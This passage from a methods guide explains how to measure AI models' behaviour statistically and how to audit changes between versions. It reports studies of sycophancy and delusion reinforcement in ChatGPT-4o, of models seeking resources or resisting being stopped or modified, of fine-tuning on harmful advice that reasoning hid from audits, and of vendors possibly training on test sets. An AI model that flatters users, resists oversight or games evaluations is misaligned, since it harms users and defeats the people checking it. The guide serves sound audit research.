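But both versions answered the same prompts, so the researchers can sort the prompts by result:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 385 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 70 |

The 455 prompts on which the versions had the same result don't help show which is better, which leaves 45. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √45, or 6.7. The actual difference is 30 − 15 = 15, or 2.2 standard errors. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This method is called McNemar's test. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rates is now 0.4 to 5.6 points.

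Pairing works because some prompts are hard for both versions and others are easy for both, and pairing removes that shared variation from the comparison. If passing under A had nothing to do with passing under B, about 68 prompts would pass only under A and 83 only under B, and the paired test would also give 1.2. Two versions of one chatbot usually fail many of the same prompts, so pairing should help. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can. But it requires both versions' results on every prompt, which readers don't have when only the two percentages are published.

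The consumer group's audit has repeats and two forms of each question, so it doesn't fit a pass-fail table. Instead, the group can measure how much the user's belief raised the endorsement rate for each question in each version, then subtract the old version's increase from the new version's. If the 200 differences average 6 points and have a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is 40/√200 = 2.8 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5.

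### Repeats and paraphrases are not new questions

Responses to the same question tend to be similar, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Working with one number per question also avoids this mistake. In the table of designs above, treating 1,000 responses to 200 questions as independent would give a standard error of 1.13 points instead of 1.92.

The design effect measures how much this clustering multiplies the variance:

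design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is now the number of responses per question and r is the correlation between them. In that example r is 0.47 and m is 5, so the design effect is 2.9, and the 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 350 independent ones.

Replies to paraphrases of the same question may not be independent either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions for each of two behaviours, had a model put each question into six wordings, and asked every wording twice, which gave 360 replies per behaviour. Where Kaplan reports a design effect, it ranges from 0.9 to 3.0, so at worst the 360 replies gave only as much information as 120 independent ones.

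Kaplan therefore calculated intervals by resampling whole stems. The software draws 30 stems at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the replies to each, and recalculates the difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Many researchers skip such steps, and Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

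### How many repeats a question needs

The answer depends on what researchers want to tell apart. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied this for audits that ask chatbots to recommend brands and count the brands they name. The paper measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1:

G = B / (B + W/n),

where B is the variance between the things compared, W is the variance between repeated answers to one prompt, and n is the number of runs.

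When three models answered 250 different questions, G was 0.84 after one run and 0.96 after five. When Gemini answered five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, G was only 0.27 after five runs, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take an estimated 56 runs, and it remains possible that no number of runs would be enough. An audit with paired prompts is closer to the Valentine's case, since it is also meant to detect small differences between nearly identical questions.

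Żatuchin recommends running a pilot to estimate both variances, W and B, and then using n = 4W/B runs for a reliability of 0.80. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them because the analysis code had substituted synthetic data for the real answers. The pilot rule has better support, and its predictions held in 37 of 39 cases on three independent datasets. Rankfor.AI, where Żatuchin works, sells a product that includes the rule.

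An audit can produce a reliable average for each condition and still miss a difference between them. Żatuchin simulated audits of one model and one prompt under two conditions, with an effect conventionally considered large. With five runs per condition, a standard rank test detected the effect only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition. With three runs per condition, the test can never reach significance, because the six ranks can be divided between the conditions in only 20 ways and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10.

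Pooling prompts makes a real difference much easier to detect. A simulated audit that combined eight prompts and three models, with five runs of each pairing, detected the large effect almost every time. It used 24 times as many answers as five runs of one prompt on one model, and it assumed that the effect was equally large for every prompt and model.

### When inconsistency is the finding

Averaging scores across runs treats the variation between them as noise, but users experience it as a chatbot that is right one day and wrong the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When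 a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of that drop comes from the stricter rule. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, all four answers will be right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If it always failed the same few families and never the others, it would score 97% under either rule. The observed average is much closer to the random case, so these models seem to fail occasionally on many easy tasks rather than constantly on a few. A buyer can't avoid such failures by keeping the chatbot away from certain topics.

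Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. Only the 136 families are independent of one another, so a family score of 86% has a margin of error of about six points, and small gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking may be chance.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has studied how consistent chatbots' answers are from day to day. The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff then annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts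 to voter ID and asylum support.

Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Asking a question once a day shows that an answer has changed, but not why. The chatbot may have varied by chance, found a different web page or received an update. If researchers also asked each question several times on the same day, they would know how much variation to expect without an update. Ten weeks of answers give strong evidence about those 22 questions but weak evidence about civic questions in general. If a chatbot got 80% of the 22 questions right, the margin of error for its accuracy on civic questions in general would be about 17 percentage points.

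### The smallest detectable difference

Researchers can calculate in advance the smallest difference their audit is likely to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. This requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

The paired audit of 500 prompts had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points, or 2.8 standard errors. It found a significant difference of three points. If that is the true difference, a second audit of the same size would find it significant only about 61% of the time, so another team could easily fail to replicate a correct result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 780 prompts. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many prompts.

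Comparing how often models show rare behaviours requires far larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Some well-known tests of misaligned behaviour use only eight questions, and repeating them any number of times is not equivalent to asking 4,000 different questions.

### Many comparisons at once

A result that would occur by chance 4% of the time is fairly convincing if researchers ran only one test, but less so if they ran many. Petri's judge can score 38 dimensions, so researchers who compare two identical versions on every dimension at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms.

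The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 38 tests, a difference has to reach about 3.2 standard errors, so the 2.2 in the example above would no longer count as significant. Żatuchin applies this correction when testing whether brand recommendations have changed over time. The correction also makes real changes harder to find, so researchers often name one main comparison before they collect any data and label the others exploratory.

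Researchers can also use a first audit to find possible differences and a second to test them. Kaplan ran a preliminary test of seven behaviours on a model trained on harmful advice. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but acceptable answers on one behaviour, self-interest, fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest, and the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of several results tends to be inflated by chance.

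### Testing a model against itself

Formulas cover only the sources of variation researchers have thought of. A null test checks the audit directly. Researchers run the audit twice on a model that hasn't changed, and it should report no difference. Kaplan built an audit around this idea and tried it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't.

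The self-interest stems test whether a model declines resources, access or influence that it doesn't need for its task. The oversight stems test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. There are also 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, that test whether it refuses. Another model classified each reply as aligned (acceptable) or not.

Every configuration answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three points, so a published change of that size could be noise. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 configurations, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

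Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. A more consistent classifier would therefore have added little precision, but more stems would have added a lot.

Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change, and cites the null test as direct evidence. The null test can't establish this because it compares two samples from the same model, which have the same style. A judge that makes different errors on two versions of a chatbot, the kind of problem Crayton describes, would still pass the test on each version.

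### Known doses of change

An audit that always reported zero difference would pass every null test, so researchers also need to show that their audit detects real changes. Kaplan created changes of known strength by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, called the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%.

Any extra training can alter a model, so the baseline was a copy trained only on correct advice. For Llama, this copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's. Without that baseline, auditors would have attributed some of the effect of training itself to the harmful content.

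The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower doses.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

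With reasoning on, the copies of Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of their training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same copies got steadily worse as that percentage rose. On medical questions outside the training data, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

The audit found no shift with reasoning on, and poor sensitivity doesn't explain this, because the audit was more precise in that setting. Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for chance variation, and the audit could detect a change of about 3 percentage points with 30 stems. The smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or when testing Llama, and 11 to 23 points for the 35 harmful requests.

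### Putting a bound on "no change"

"No significant difference" can mean that two versions are nearly the same or that the audit was too small to tell. Kaplan separates these cases by reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference.

For the 75% copy with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points in either direction. For the 25% copy with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2 points. Neither difference was significant, but only the first result rules out a change of five points. The consumer group could use the same method before reporting that an update had not made the chatbot more sycophantic. It should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, which Kaplan did not formally do.

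Even the 2.9-point bound is too narrow, because it leaves out variation between servers. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its scores varied by up to about three points. The comparisons with reasoning off all ran on one server, so this variation doesn't affect them.

### Why reasoning hid the shift

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the 75% copy scored 21 points below the baseline with no reasoning and 5 points below it with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a long paragraph. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the change, though that result is less certain.

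Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies, so the model was not planning misconduct and then giving a clean answer. Readings of the model's internal state also moved with the dose, covering 71% of the distance to the fully harmful copy at a 75% dose. These readings are hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice had already moved them about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

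Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mostly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the original safety training. Training a copy of the model on answers that include reasoning would help to decide between these explanations.

The effect may be larger or smaller in ChatGPT or Claude, because Kaplan tested two small models, trained most copies only once, and studied deliberate changes rather than a company's own updates. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some of the shift, since the longest reasoning seemed to go with worse answers. But companies and their customers do shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. An audit run only with reasoning on could pass a model that behaves much worse with less reasoning or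 none, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off and reporting how long the model was allowed to reason.

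## Comparing versions and tracking change over time

Kaplan trained the altered copies of each model and so knew what had changed. Researchers who follow a commercial chatbot rarely know what has changed between audits. If the consumer group repeats its audit in six months and gets a different score, the company may have released a new model, altered the old one without saying so, or changed nothing. The group's judge may also have changed.

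### Successors, silent changes and retirements

Change is easiest to study when a company releases a new model under a new name, such as GPT-5.6 Sol after GPT-4.1. Users can see that the model is new, and researchers can test both models on the same day as long as the company still offers the old one.

A silent update can take two forms. Sometimes the model stays the same and only the servers, safety filters or default settings change. Facchini (2026) calls this version drift in *Auditing a Moving Target*. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three bugs that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In other cases, the same name starts to refer to a different model. Google announced in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers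 who missed the announcement could have audited the new model and published the results under the old name.

Finally, a company can retire a model. Unless someone else still runs it, nobody can repeat the audit, and the stored responses are the only evidence of how the model behaved.

The claims researchers can make depend on the model name they use in their requests. Dated names in an API are usually *pinned snapshots*, each tied to one saved version. Names ending in "latest" are *moving aliases*, which the company can point at a newer version at any time.

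| What the researchers tested | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | How that version behaved, as the company ran it on the test dates |
| Moving alias, such as gpt-5-chat-latest | What the name returned on the test dates. A later difference may come from a new model |
| Chat interface | How the product behaved on the test dates, for that type of account |
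| Downloaded weights | How that exact model behaves. Others can run the same files years later |

A pinned model name doesn't fix everything that can affect a chatbot's responses. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies, four of which offered pinned names. Anthropic made the firmest promise that the model behind the name would stay the same, but that promise doesn't cover servers, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says its server configuration changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output.

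### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of changes between versions. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving them the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

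In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on a list of primes, so much of the apparent loss of ability was a change in the model's usual guess.

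Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from this balanced set. They don't fully resolve the objection, because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 19 in 20 composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with factors that small. A model that labels even numbers and multiples of five as composite, and everything else as prime, would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

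The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt told it to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March model scored only 59.6%. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the model stopped following the instruction to reason than that it knew less mathematics.

The programming results show the same problem more clearly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June model put extra text around its code. When the researchers removed that text, the share rose from about 50% to 70%. Both results are useful because software that fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program would have broken in June, while a programmer who copied out the code would have been better off. In Scientific American's *Yes,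 AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving.

Chishti and colleagues cite the fall to 10% as a change that happened without a new version. A customer whose alias moved from one snapshot to the other would have seen it that way. But the researchers who measured the fall compared two named snapshots that were both available, which is a stronger design because they could run the two side by side.

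Testing at only two dates can also miss a change. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month, and the model's score for recognising emotions in text was 24.9% in June, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September. Comparing only June and September would have shown a difference of 0.2 percentage points and missed the rise in July.

### ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 with deluded users

Kirgis and colleagues compared how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 responded when a user showed signs of mania, believed in a conspiracy or drifted into pseudo-science. They took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, an existing test, and ran each one with both models, once through the API and once on the website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The auditor, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion but was not supposed to start it.

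Two research assistants and a judge, GPT-5, graded every response for four bad behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four good ones (pushing back, calming the user, moving to safer topics and suggesting outside help). Each instance counted for 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength. The table gives the average points per response from the human graders:

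| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Good behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

On the website, ChatGPT-5's score for bad behaviour was less than a third of ChatGPT-4o's. The difference is 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 14 conversations per model. The rise in the good-behaviour score, from 2.39 to 3.22, is smaller than its standard error.

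Bad behaviour fell by 10.75 points through the API, about twice the 5.14-point drop on the website, mostly because ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. Researchers who used only the API would have correctly concluded that the new version was better, but would have overestimated how much the public's chatbot had improved.

ChatGPT-5 still scored 0.78 for flattery on the website, down from 1.66. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, but the number may be lower because one strong instance counts as three points. The averages also don't show when the models suggested outside help. Both did so about equally often on the website, but ChatGPT-4o did it mostly near the start and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end, when a user who is getting worse needs it more.

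The two human graders agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual responses across all eight behaviours. The correlation was 0.68 for suggesting help, 0.21 for flattery and 0.09 for harmful advice, so the separate scores for harmful advice deserve little trust. Each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 (0.51 and 0.50) than with the other. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, because the models differed so much.

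Results for the same model name can differ sharply between dates. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 conversations through gpt-5-chat-latest with Spiral-Bench's August run, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5's grades. The model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. Human graders found a smaller difference in the October conversations, scoring good behaviour only 2.6 times as high as bad. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two runs, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal.

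Kirgis and colleagues write that the behaviour changed although the version remained the same. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI may have pointed it at a newer model. The effect is the same for anyone relying on the August result, but the reversal is not evidence that a pinned model can change this much. A steady API score also doesn't show that a product has stayed the same, since Grok's website answers shifted while its API answers remained steady.

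### The same audit thirteen months later

Facchini was able to test a pinned model and used a much larger sample. In this audit, a model reads a pitch for a language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university, and decides whether to invest and how much. Combining 36 names with six universities, three elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), gives 216 founder profiles. Each model evaluated every profile 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, adding five other pitches in the last round, for a total of 248,400 API calls.

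Founders from elite universities received more money on average in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October the preference also appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, since a degree may predict success. The preference was convenient to track because it was large and every model had it.

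The table shows how much more the models invested, on average, in founders from elite universities:

| Company | 2025 model | 2026 successor | What happened to the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: €16,950 | GPT-5.6 Sol: €24,987 | Still available, with shutdown set for January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: €21,051 | Shut down in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: €31,421 | V4 Pro: €75,055 | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the service Facchini used |
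| Mistral | Large 2411: €24,084 | Large 2512: €19,691 | Retired in May 2026 |

Only GPT-4.1 was available under the same name in both years. With identical prompts, its preference for elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 when measured again five weeks later. An advantage for founders with French names also disappeared. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 answers, as independent units. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses.

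Facchini also retested five models under the same names in October, five weeks after the first test. Three showed no clear change, but the preference in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. The preference in GPT-5.6 Sol halved, though that change didn't pass the stricter test. With only one repeat per model, Facchini can't say whether Claude's rise came from an update or from ordinary variation between runs.

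The choice of measure could also hide a change or create one. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an audit that looked only at them would have reported a large improvement. Mistral's gap fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's investments varied much less. Researchers who follow a bias over time should report both the raw gap and the standardised one.

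### How long a yearly audit lasts

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. If the tool runs on another company's model, that company may retire the model sooner. None of the six companies Facchini studied promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months for the models in the study but gave three months. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

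Facchini's results don't show that a typical New York audit is wrong after a year, because they concern investment rather than hiring, and New York's audits compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, not by university. GPT-4.1's preference for female founders was fairly steady, at 0.18 standard deviations in 2025, 0.22 a year later and 0.18 five weeks after that. A gender audit of that model might have stayed roughly right for the whole year. DeepSeek's preference for women, however, rose from 0.19 in the old model to 0.54 in the new one, so an employer who switched to the new model the day after an audit would have had results for a model it no longer used.

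The age of an audit therefore matters less than whether the model has changed since. Facchini proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit and that every response should be labeled with the version that produced it. Regulators could also require tests across a company's successive models. This would show whether a bias persists, but the size of the bias in the current model would still have to be measured separately. An employer who runs a downloaded model on its own computers has more reason to rely on a yearly audit, because nobody else can change the model.

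### Four families of open models

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores carry over from one generation of a model to the next. They tested three generations each of four downloadable model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points between generations, compared with the roughly 2.2 points they estimated chance alone would produce. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so newer models did not reliably score better.

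Fan and colleagues limit their claim to these models under their own procedure, and don't extend it to commercial APIs or larger models. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, every model was small, and the generations differed in size and training as well as age. They also decline to recommend re-auditing at fixed intervals, because their data track changes between releases rather than over set periods of time.

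Some of the change in scores may again come from answer format. The software cut every response off at 64 tokens, and one of the three prompt styles asked for reasoning before the answer. A wordier new model could reach the limit before answering, and the script could then take a letter from the middle of its reasoning as the answer. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% in one generation, a drop large enough to justify checking the raw responses, but Fan and colleagues kept only the totals.

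### A repeatable version audit

The consumer group can avoid most of these problems if it plans the second audit when it runs the first.

1. **Keep a core set of prompts unchanged.** The rest of the instrument also stays the same, and new questions get their own score.
2. **Add fresh prompts every time.** They should come from the same source as the core set, and both versions should answer them. If the new version endorses false beliefs 10 points less often on the core questions but only 2 points less often on fresh ones, the company may have trained it on the core set.
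3. **Run the old and new versions side by side.** Alternating between them in random order keeps a busy server or a passing fault from affecting only one. Facchini ran prompts in fixed blocks and recommends alternating in future studies. Asking the old version everything twice, as in Kaplan's null test, shows how much difference to expect by chance. When a company announces a retirement, the group should run the old version one last time.
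4. **Store every response and score old and new ones with the same judge.** Suppose the judge flagged 15% of responses in March and 21% in September. If the September judge also flags 20% of the stored March responses, five of the six points came from the judge.
5. **Decide in advance what would count as a failure.** Chishti and colleagues recommend separate limits for each kind of risk. The group might accept a small rise in bad diet advice but none in advice to stop taking insulin.
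6. **Repeat the audit when something changes.** A new release, a retirement notice, a redirected name or a new version label in the API's responses should each trigger one.

The limits for flagging a change have to allow for chance. Chishti and colleagues tested their method by entering 25 programming prompts on Claude's website, three to five times each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change. With so few runs, ordinary variation explains the result at least as well. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition, and that outsiders can't tell whether a difference comes from new weights, new filters, new servers or chance.

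Companies can change a model without announcing it, so the group also needs a small regular check, perhaps 50 prompts a month. If it uses a 5% significance test each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It should therefore follow any alarm with a full audit before publicly reporting a change.

### When the judge changes

Re-scoring old responses works when researchers can stop and compare two rounds, but a company that scores its chatbot continuously needs to know straight away whether a falling score comes from the chatbot or the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests mixing in a fixed set of human-labelled responses for the judge to score repeatedly. The responses and labels never change, so if the judge's scores on them shift by more than chance, the judge must have changed.

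Li tried this with two real changes. The method identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs where the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge received a stricter scoring prompt. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. But the fixed responses can't show whether the judge misjudges responses in a new version's style, so the group would still need people to label some new responses.

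It can be hard to identify a changed judge afterwards. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes a program that answers questions in 11 styles, such as step by step or with analogies. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the program uses the winning styles more often. Liu measured how far the program's learned preferences carried over from one kind of task to another, where 0 means not at all and anything above 0.5 is strong. Eight runs in May averaged 1.18, but eight runs in June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name, all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent update to GPT-4o is the only plausible explanation.

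Other explanations are at least as plausible. A judge whose preferences had changed should produce smaller or different numbers, not eight exact zeros. Even a judge that chose at random produced clearly unequal weights for the styles in Liu's baseline. The zeros look more like the output of a program that received no usable verdicts. Liu also discarded another GPT-4o result as a data error because it showed zero preference and zero accuracy, which failed requests might produce.

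Liu accessed GPT-4o through a third-party service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines such services and warns that studies using unverified ones may measure a different model from the one they name. Liu confirmed the model name in the request, but that doesn't prove which model answered.

On 27 June, Liu repeated the test with the same dated model through a different third-party service, and the strong effect returned, at about 1.0 to 1.25 in one direction and 0.95 to 1.17 in the other. Liu takes this as confirmation that the June zeros came from an update. That would require OpenAI to have changed a pinned snapshot and changed it back within weeks, or to have served different versions to different customers. The zeros could also have come from a fault or a substituted model at the first service, which would require neither. The judge's raw replies from June would help settle the question,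 because failed requests would have left errors or blanks instead of the verdicts a changed judge would have returned.

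## Reusing an audit design on other systems, languages and tasks

An audit takes a lot of work to design, so other organisations may want to borrow the consumer group's design instead of building their own. Suppose a Norwegian patients' charity translates the 200 health questions and puts them to a pharmacy chain's chatbot. The script runs without errors, the judge scores every response, and the chatbot endorses the user's false belief 0% of the time. But nearly all the responses are the same sentence, "Please ask one of our pharmacists", so the 0% result doesn't show that the chatbot corrects false beliefs.

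The *software* has carried over, because it sent the prompts and stored the answers. The *instrument* hasn't carried over, because a low score on the original chatbot meant that it corrected people's mistakes, while a low score here means only that the chatbot won't discuss medicines. The *finding* hasn't carried over either. The new version of the original chatbot may be more sycophantic than the old one, but the charity can't infer anything about the pharmacy's product from that. An instrument can carry over when the finding doesn't, just as a thermometer works in a second house with a different temperature. A finding about a company's API may not even apply to the company's own website, and a finding about a retired model may not apply to its successor.

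The software is usually the easiest part of an audit to reuse. Simula's *SimpleAudit*, a free tool developed with the Norwegian Directorate of Health, connects to dozens of model providers, and one setting changes the language the auditor writes in. It will return a score between 0 and 100 for almost any model, even if the audit is no longer a valid test in the new setting.

### Checking an instrument without known answers

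Gautam and colleagues, who built SimpleAudit, ran the fullest test so far of an audit instrument without labelled answers. They tested Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each paired with a copy that no longer tended to refuse requests. The auditors and judges ranged from 4 to 122 billion parameters and were always at least as large as the target. The team ran every combination through the same eight Norwegian scenarios ten times.

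The instrument should first be able to detect a known difference. Gautam and colleagues measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered copy. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every ordinary run scores higher than every altered one. Ten runs of each make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 is equivalent to ranking two pairs wrongly. With the two largest local auditors and judges, the values ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, and the lowest had a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.00. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a judge marks every run ten points lower.

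The scores should also depend more on the target than on who questions it or marks it. For this, Gautam and colleagues used partial η² (eta squared):

partial η² = V / (V + U),

where V is the variation in scores linked to one factor and U is the variation that target, auditor and judge together leave unexplained. The formula leaves out the variation linked to the other two factors, so the three values aren't shares of one total, and here they add up to 1.05. The last column below converts them into approximate shares.

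| Factor | Partial η² (95% interval) | Approximate share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.62) | 38% |
| Auditor | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.39) | 14% |
| Judge | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.34) | 12% |
| Unexplained | – | 36% |

The target is the largest factor, but it accounts for less than half of the variation. Half of the targets had lost their refusals, which made the differences between targets unusually large. Among the ordinary models, which are closer to what a buyer compares, partial η² was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. By the same conversion, the auditor and judge together affected the scores nearly as much as the target did.

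Gautam and colleagues argue that the judge matters less than these figures suggest, because a strict judge lowers both targets' scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. They didn't measure how much of the judge's effect cancels out this way, and Crayton's experiment with invented entities suggests that a judge's errors can differ between the things it compares.

Finally, the average score should settle as researchers repeat the audit. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the average of all ten by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough, but even a much noisier score would show the same ninefold drop. This is because the nine runs are among the ten, and leaving one run out always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average. The 8.3-point figure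 is more useful because it implies that a fresh average of ten runs would typically miss the long-run average by nearly three points. Detecting small differences between targets therefore takes more runs or more scenarios.

### An auditor can be too strong

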